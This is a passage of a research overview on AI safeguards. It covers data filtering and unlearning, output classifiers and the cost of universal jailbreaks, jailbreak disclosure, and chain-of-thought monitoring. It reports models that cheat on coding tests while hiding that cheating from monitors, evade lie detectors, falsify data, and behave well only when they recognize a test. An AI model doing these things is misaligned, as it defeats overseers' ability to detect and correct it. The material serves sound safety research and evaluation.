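Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said at FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that filtering works only for an ability that is self-contained, hard to reconstruct from what remains, and safe for the model to lack. She estimated that this covers roughly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and little else. It excludes most of cybersecurity, where the skill needed to find a flaw also helps to repair it.

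Filtering is also a poor way to change how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text didn't consistently make models harder to retrain into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost anything, because neither requires precise knowledge. There is little reason to expect filtering to prevent a model from becoming hostile, though it may deprive a hostile model of some facts.

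### Open-weight models

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, without its developer knowing. At the Seoul workshop, Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI said that fifteen minutes of searching was enough to find and download an open model with its refusals already removed. The decisive question for these models is therefore whether dangerous knowledge is gone or only hidden. If it is hidden, one person can recover it and share the retrained model, so nobody else has to repeat the work.

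People who use a model through a company's servers normally can't access its weights. If the company sells retraining as a service, it can inspect the customer's data and test the retrained model. Hiding dangerous knowledge is then one obstacle among several, and the company can close the account of someone who keeps trying to reach it. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to access may be sufficient for safety. They still prefer removal because nobody can test every jailbreak.

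Removal also gives a company better evidence that a dangerous ability is gone. If determined retraining can't quickly restore the ability, clever prompts probably can't elicit it either. The model can still use dangerous information when someone supplies the text, but this can be useful when the company runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted researchers a model that can consult a database of sensitive biology, and giving the public the same model without the database.

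### Unlearning on the five tests

Methods that alter a finished model hold up badly once an attacker knows how they work. Earlier researchers had reported that a standard automated jailbreak didn't work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted the jailbreak to the way RMU works and raised the model's score from 30% to 54%. Filtering the training data holds up much better, because an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works still has to find the missing text and teach it to the model.

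Filtering training data makes dangerous knowledge harder to recover, though far less so than encryption would. It can multiply the retraining an attacker needs by ten or more, but the computing may still cost less than dinner for two. Getting the data and skill is harder, but with open weights an attacker has to do that only once. Altering a model after training adds very little work for an attacker who can retrain it.

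Filtering the training data passes the removal test for knowledge stored in the weights. Confining the knowledge to parts of the network that can be deleted and distilling the model into a fresh network have also passed it in small experiments. RMU and similar methods fail it. None of these methods stops a model from using dangerous text that the user supplies.

A developer who picks an unlearning method by its WMDP score will tend to pick the one that best hides dangerous knowledge, so the result on selection depends on having a thorough retraining test that wasn't used to choose the method. Filtering is less exposed to this problem, but not immune. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of banned words from WMDP documents and then measured success with WMDP questions, so their filter may miss more of the dangerous biology that WMDP doesn't cover.

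The main weakness of filtering is that its mistakes are hard to fix. If the filter misses a dangerous subject, the developer has to retrain the model or fall back on a method that hides the subject. A company that runs the model on its own servers can hide the subject within days while it prepares to retrain. Neither fix helps with copies of published weights that people have already downloaded.

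## Output filters and the price of an attack

An output filter leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and is meant to block it before it reaches the user. Because the filter is a separate system, a company that hosts the model can replace the filter without retraining the model. The best safeguards, which include filters, have raised the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak from minutes to hours. This protects the public less than it might, because an attacker can send the same request to a less protected model.

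### How developers build a filter

Anthropic starts with a written list of rules that it calls a constitution, which is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The rules name both permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the method, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the other steps. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests and answers on every subject in the rules. The developers use other programs to translate and reword this material, and to rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. They then use it to train a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. They also train the classifier on harmless requests, so that it doesn't learn to treat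 all chemistry as dangerous.

One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate is too high. The system can't wait for the complete answer because users read the words as they appear.

The developers have to decide what counts as too high. A low threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. If $D(\tau)$ is the share of attacks that the filter catches at threshold $\tau$, and $W(\tau)$ the share of harmless requests it blocks, Sharma and colleagues set a limit $w$ on wrongful blocks and looked for

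$$\max_{\tau}\; D(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad W(\tau) \le w.$$

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small $W$ means many mistakes. Suppose ten requests in a million are harmful. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless requests, more than 100 for each harmful one it catches. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary ones, so scientists face more than their share of these mistakes. GovAI recommends giving vetted researchers separate access, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions for them.

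### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic had outside attackers test a prototype for two months. The company gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described the system's design to them, and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, even though the graders accepted answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

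The prototype was strong partly because it was strict. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on thousands of machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude's refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

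Unlike those attacks, people could adapt to the filter. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The filter held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. They could see from an automatic grader which answers were detailed enough, help that a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also made no repairs during the week.

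A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than an occasional success because building a weapon takes many steps. The best attacker on the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If somebody had a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten independent steps, their chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation and stress that it is only illustrative. Somebody with a universal jailbreak gets nearly every answer, so the need for many steps no longer stops them.

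### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with attacks on an older design that used two classifiers. One checked only the request and the other only the answer, so some attacks got past both. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run.

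A later design does most of the checking with a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computing. In the final system, a probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The probe's and classifier's scores then count about equally in the decision to block.

The table shows how four designs did against human attackers. A serious break means a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

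| Design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Extra computing, relative to the first design | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that refers cases to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

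Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of attacks. The system clearly takes less compute to run than the first design, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. If it had been as easy to break as the first design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The participants also found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

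### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that works with developers to attack their models before criminals do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, because a publicly known attack worked. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. If an expert's time cost \$200 an hour, the price of a jailbreak would have risen from about \$33 to \$1,400.

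The institute still broke every system it tested. It links the improvement to additional safeguards, including filters like Anthropic's, and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks. More capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Developers have defended models far better against some kinds of misuse than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK AI Security Institute's team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies expected attackers to keep improving alongside defenders. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

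### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, has put a dollar price on a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four leading models in June and July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

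To save money, the researchers first ran each attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Attacks that worked on at least half of a domain's requests were tested on 24 more, and those that passed again were tested on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one domain.

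| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,000 |

The first two prices are the cost of the tests divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so finding all 63 for Grok cost about \$3,650. They include the cost of using the models but not of building the toolkit, which Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has. For an attacker without the toolkit, the prices are useful mainly for comparing models.

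Skill made a large difference. About 6% of random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, which fits the institute's finding that developers' safeguards are strongest for this subject.

That result is weaker than it looks, because people who checked a sample of answers found that the automatic graders had missed a third of the successful attacks in biology. If the graders missed successes at that rate for every attack, one that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The miss rate must vary between attacks, though, since expert-guided attacks did clear the bar for biology on an earlier Grok model. The zeros for Claude and GPT are more convincing, because the final human review found no successful attacks in 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

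Timm and colleagues didn't test whether the harmful answers were accurate. Getting past a filter can make an answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. An attacker might therefore pay for a jailbreak and get bad advice. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't rely on it.

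### What finding nothing shows

The \$14,000 figure comes from a search that found nothing. Suppose that a share $p$ of the attacks in the pool are universal. The chance that $n$ random ones include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 failures, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than three attacks in 1,000 are universal. An attacker drawing at random from the same pool would then have to test more than 330 attacks, on average, to find a universal one. If each test cost \$40, the search would cost at least \$13,000 on average. Timm and colleagues do a more detailed version of this calculation with their own testing costs.

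The bound depends partly on how long the testers searched. If they had tried only 100 attacks on the same model and found nothing, the bound would have been about a tenth as high. It also applies only to the average cost. If exactly three attacks in 1,000 were universal, more than a quarter of attackers would find one for a third of the average cost or less.

The larger limitation is that the bound covers only attacks in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a live target because running them on every request would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. Despite its size, their test is therefore closer to a fixed list than to an adaptive attack. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6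 Sol, one of the two models with a zero in the table, to help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI accepts this limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its summary of the project, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model fails FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards if known or easily found attacks of this fixed kind reliably get dangerous help from it. Failure is good evidence that a developer has done too little, because other companies already stop these attacks with publicly described defences, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is secure.

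### Newer models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers models released since FAR.AI's test. It gives the chance that a single attempt to get harmful help succeeds. The rates below are for three models whose reports appeared in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
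| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful biology answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 11 for Gemini 4 Neon. One harmful answer is far less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices. They show that a newer model can still give a harmful answer to someone who keeps trying.

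Gray Swan also ran a public contest from November 16 to 27. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% worked. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants got past any model, although many of the entrants presumably knew more about jailbreaks than an ordinary user.

### Which attackers a price stops

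A price of \$58 stops people who are only curious, and perhaps people who can't assemble the tools. A price of \$14,000 would stop many more, but it is less than half the \$30,000 that Clymer and colleagues took as the upper limit for an amateur, and it would hardly deter an organised group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

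Automation makes attacks easier still by replacing expert work with computing. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 2026, a guest described training AI systems to attack other models. The guest also described jailbreaks researchers found on small open-weight models that then worked on leading commercial ones. Developers can automate too, and Sharma and colleagues used machine-written attacks to train their classifiers. But the seven hours the institute's experts needed in 2025 may be a poor guide to how long an attacker with good tools needs now.

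An attacker can also choose which model to break, so if several models can give the same help, the price of that help is the lowest price of breaking any of them. In FAR.AI's random search, someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would have paid to break Grok, however much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on their filters. Attackers may have a choice even with a single model, since GovAI notes that developers may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

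This weakens the case for any single company's filter but doesn't destroy it. The best-protected models are often among the most capable, and a weaker model may not be able to give the same help. If it can't, a good filter keeps the most dangerous help hard to get until a poorly protected model catches up. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer and suggests using it to strengthen governance and society's defences. Its 2025 report put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a filter, so the filter on a leading model may delay access to any particular ability by less than a year. Whether that counts as progress depends largely on how people use the delay.

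### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

A company that knows about a jailbreak can quickly repair its filter by adding examples of the attack to the training data, changing the written rules or lowering the threshold. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies often don't find out about jailbreaks, because outside researchers have no good way to report them.

According to their survey of the leading companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. To report a weapons-related jailbreak, a researcher has to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which may last after the company has fixed the problem. The agreement may also prevent the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security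 flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Users can instead report a bad answer through the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Google may be right that a lasting solution takes years, but that is a poor reason to refuse a report, because a temporary fix still helps if it arrives before somebody uses the jailbreak. A form for reporting a single answer also gives researchers no way to explain the method that produced it.

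The companies have a good reason for some secrecy, since criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and want researchers to keep the details private but be free to describe the problem in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. An independent body would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected company at once. Ordinary software has had such a coordinator since 1988. Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, in which researchers need no confidentiality agreement and may tell other companies, so this openness is workable for at least some dangerous subjects.

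Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers, so both writers have a stake in the argument. But if the independent body they propose published repair times for each model, outsiders could see whether companies pass the repair test, which they can't do now.

### Output filters on the five tests

Filters keep some of their value when attackers know the general design. Anthropic described its prototype to the people attacking it, and they still found no universal jailbreak in two months. However, they couldn't study the classifier itself. Nasr and colleagues used ample computing power to get past all four filters they attacked.

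The best filters make attackers work harder than refusal training alone does. They have helped lengthen the search for a jailbreak from minutes to hours, and the final system in Anthropic's tests may be stronger still. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak has to do that work only once.

Filters fail the removal test because the knowledge stays in the model and a blocked attacker can try a different model. Filters protect most when no poorly protected model can give the same help.

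The result on selection depends on who writes the attacks. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the same attacks to choose the weights for two classifiers and to score the combination, although equal weights did nearly as well. A developer could also train a filter to do well on FAR.AI's leaderboard without making it much stronger against other attacks. Outside attackers who invent new methods give a fairer test, and Anthropic's newest filter did well against them.

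Filters can be easier to repair than any measure that requires retraining the model, provided that the company hosts the model and learns about the jailbreak in time. At present, learning in time often depends on whether a researcher happens to know the right person to contact.

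## Monitoring and the effect of training against a warning sign

An output filter blocks harmful text before it reaches a user. Monitoring is meant to reveal that a model is misbehaving, even when no user asked it to. It helps people find the problem but doesn't stop it. Once developers reward a model for not triggering the monitor, the absence of a warning becomes much harder to interpret.

### Actions, reasoning and internal activity

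A monitor is usually a language model that reads a record of what another model did and scores it for signs of trouble. The simplest record covers actions, such as the commands the model runs and the files it changes. Some misbehaviour, such as deleting a company's backups, is obvious from this record, but other misbehaviour looks innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on AI safety research. It would be hard to tell from the model's actions alone whether it was holding back or couldn't do any better.

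Most leading models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that models about to cheat often write this in their CoT, with phrases such as "Let's hack". It also explains why the text is informative. Nearly all leading models compute each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only through the tokens the model writes. A calculation with too many steps for one pass therefore has to go through the text, much as a person doing long multiplication has to write down the intermediate results.

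The model therefore needs its notes when a task is hard enough. It may not need the notes it writes on an easier task, so it could stop writing them. Even the notes it needs may leave out incriminating details.

Developers can also monitor the numbers inside the network. The linear probe in Anthropic's newest filter checks for harmful answers this way, using little compute, and similar probes can look for signs of lying. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that companies were starting to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced methods were not yet mature enough for most safety-critical uses.

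OpenAI compares monitors that can read different parts of the record. Its score combines the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches with the share of innocent behaviour it leaves alone:

$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that could read only the actions.

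### Penalizing bad thoughts

If a model's reasoning reveals that it plans to cheat, an obvious response is to penalize that reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to make the automatic tests pass without solving the problem. A less capable model monitored its reasoning and caught much of the cheating. They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, which penalized the model for thinking about cheating.

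The model improved and behaved better under light pressure, but under heavier pressure it kept cheating at a significant rate while its reasoning no longer included thoughts about cheating.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose the model gets 1 point for passing the tests and 0 for failing them, and loses $c$ points if its reasoning is flagged. On a problem too hard to solve honestly, it gets 0 for an honest attempt, $1-c$ for cheating openly and 1 for cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. The penalty makes open cheating less attractive, but hidden cheating still scores highest. Only a penalty for the cheating itself would change that, and the developer may be unable to detect cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention.

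Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They made 65,000 examples in which a user asks a question and the model has the relevant facts. In one example, a finance chief asks an entertainment app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable material to children. One answer admits this and the other denies it. They then used a lie detector, trained on a language model's internal activity, to help decide which answers to reward. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. This scoring represents busy reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector warns them.

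If the detector catches a share $d$ of a model's lies, lying earns on average

$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d,$$

which beats the truth only when $d$ is below one third. A model that lies indiscriminately would therefore do worse than an honest one against even a mediocre detector. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector always misses earns 2 points every time.

Whether models found such lies depended on how they were trained. Models that wrote their own answers during training could explore, and they sometimes ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers. This training produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers had little room to explore, and they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

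The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their makers had already trained them to be honest. A more capable model might find the detector's gaps sooner. Still, training against a detector does not always fail, and the experiment gives developers something to measure and adjust.

### A thousand candidate models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are bad. A monitor flags 90 of the bad ones and none of the good ones. The developer can discard the flagged models or train them until the monitor stops flagging them. Say this training makes half of the flagged models good, while the other half stay bad but learn to evade the monitor.

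| | Models | Bad models | Share bad | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| Flagged models discarded | 910 | 10 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Flagged models trained | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 0 |

Training cuts the share of bad models almost in half, but leaves it five times as high as discarding does. The result depends mostly on the assumption that half of the flagged models learn to hide. If that share is $h$, the share of bad models after training is

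$$\frac{10 + 90h}{1000}.$$

This equals the 1.1% from discarding only if $h$ is also about 1.1%, or one flagged model in 90. If every flagged model learned to hide, the share would still be 10%, and the developer would have lost all 90 warnings. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that $h$ can vary widely with the detector and the training method, so a developer can't take $h$ from someone else's experiment.

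Discarding the flagged models has another advantage, because the developer can still study all 90 and knows that its methods go wrong in at least 9% of cases. Training against the warning sign removes most of the reason to investigate. Training is still tempting because in practice a developer may have only one model, which took months to build, and discarding it means starting again.

Discarding flagged models can also select for hiding if developers do it repeatedly. If each new batch comes from the same process as the first, regardless of earlier results, the share of bad models among the survivors stays at 1.1%. But developers usually build on the models that passed. Suppose they make each new batch of 1,000 by modifying the last survivors, that hidden bad models produce more hidden bad models, and that a tenth of the good ones turn bad each time. The monitor still catches nine tenths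 of the newly bad ones. The share of survivors that are bad but unflagged reaches 6.5% after five rounds, more than after training against the flag, and about 16% after ten.

Korbak and colleagues point out that using a monitor to find and repair flaws in training tasks could, over many training runs, have an effect similar to training on the monitor's verdict. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because each round keeps whatever the monitor missed.

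### Fragile readability

Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Their position paper had about 40 contributors from the leading companies, universities and AISI. Among them were Rohin Shah, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, who differ on how dangerous future models are likely to be. The contributors recommended that developers monitor models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, measure how much it reveals, and consider that measurement when deciding whether to train or release a model.

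They called it fragile because it depends on how developers build models today. Early language models learned mostly from text that people had written or judged. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct final answers, and those rewards don't depend on whether the notes are readable. Developers may put pressure on the notes directly, for example by rewarding short or inoffensive ones. Pressure can also be indirect, because the same weights produce the notes and the answer. Training a model to give pleasant answers may therefore make its notes more pleasant too. And a new design could let a model reason at length without writing anything.

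Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether companies should show a model's reasoning to users. Users might spot problems, but embarrassing passages would push companies to train the reasoning to look safe. They also didn't want an absolute rule against training the reasoning, because some kinds of supervision might improve the model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of readability.

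Even companies that try to protect the reasoning have trained on it by accident. While training some recent models, OpenAI used grading programs that could read the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. The graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and OpenAI's measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research found this mostly reassuring, but showed how both checks could miss serious harm. Graders with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes for one model. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those episodes, and lost points only when it did so, the penalty would affect 15 in every million training episodes. The overall measures would barely change, but the model could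 learn never to mention that wish. Redwood Research put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

Such a model might still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, but its developers would have missed an early sign of its aims. While training three models, including Claude Mythos, Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the mistake went unnoticed for a long time, and that a different error had earlier exposed the reasoning of one of these models.

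Keeping the reasoning away from the reward may not be enough either. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write mathematical reasoning in the style of various characters. Their reasoning became less revealing in general, though they weren't trained to hide anything. It stayed more revealing when the misbehaviour took a lot of reasoning, and asking the models to be open recovered some of the loss. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces a similar loss to rewards that don't match what the developer wants.

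Developers may also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), rewarding reasoning that helps a monitor predict a model's behaviour made the reasoning more informative, even in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement holds up after further training or in a model that tries to avoid detection.

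### Oversight in 2026

In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues concluded that oversight depends on features of current models that are likely to erode. They interviewed 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. They judged written reasoning the most informative thing to monitor, and considered monitoring actions a minimum that isn't enough alone. UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says existing methods largely work well on today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become dominant, and whether watching and restricting actions would be enough if they did.

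Some of the expected decline in monitorability came quickly. In March, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, it reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra revealed substantially less than that of earlier models. Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and can do many more tasks without writing any. The difference from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. In a few tests, however, Astra's reasoning gave a justification that looked independent but concealed what had influenced the answer.

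Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by asking models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as an early warning because a model needs such control before it can deliberately disguise its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it doesn't yet know why the control increased.

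OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both models, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is fairly weak evidence because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning. If it caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of GPT-5.6 Sol's, Astra would have had half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Tests that measure actions are better evidence. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security puzzles and left a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55% of attempts, and Astra never did.

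Other companies report similar trends. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning legible but harder to monitor than that of past models, and that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that he expected models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

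Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring a model's reasoning depends on five conditions: the model must need to write its reasoning, the text must be readable, it must reflect the computation behind the answer, a monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour from it, and it must reveal more than the model's actions do. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some of the relevant measurements, but none publishes them all. They want companies to publish the full set and let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning. They point out that publication may not be enough, because OpenAI released Astra after reporting the decline itself. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses beyond some limit without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

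### Tests that a model can recognize

A test of behaviour measures what a model does in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the test works only while it goes unrecognized, which makes it a form of obscurity. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m$ in ordinary use, recognizes a share $r$ of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will observe

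$$m_{\text{observed}} = (1-r)\,m.$$

If the model recognizes 95% of tests, a true rate of 10% will look like 0.5%.

Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models read transcripts and estimated whether each came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the four open-weight models would rank the test as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Leading commercial models also did well above chance. But judging a finished transcript is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task, so these figures don't measure $r$ directly.

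Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned in May that models' awareness of being tested undermines the evidence from those tests. It later examined Astra and found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models would falsify data equally often when unaware of being tested, and only Astra recognized this test, Astra would have had to recognize it in 99.5% of runs to produce that difference. Astra mentioned being tested far less often than that, but a model can recognize a test without saying so. Apollo concluded that the low rates gave little evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

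The effect of recognizing a test is also uncertain. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* found that cheating changed greatly when the instructions mentioned a benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognizing a test and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities. Developers therefore need to measure both. Counting remarks about being tested will become a worse measure of recognition as models' reasoning reveals less.

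A test that models have learned to recognize is hard to replace completely. Developers can write a new scenario in an hour, but models may still recognize it by features that artificial scenarios share, such as a convenient temptation or an unrealistically tidy office.

Tests built from real work are harder for a model to recognize as tests. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks and asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the replay 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.8% in the original records. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also adjust its internal activity during a test. In one experiment, they trained a model to behave differently under test, then used this method to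 make it behave as it did with real users.

### Reasons to keep monitoring

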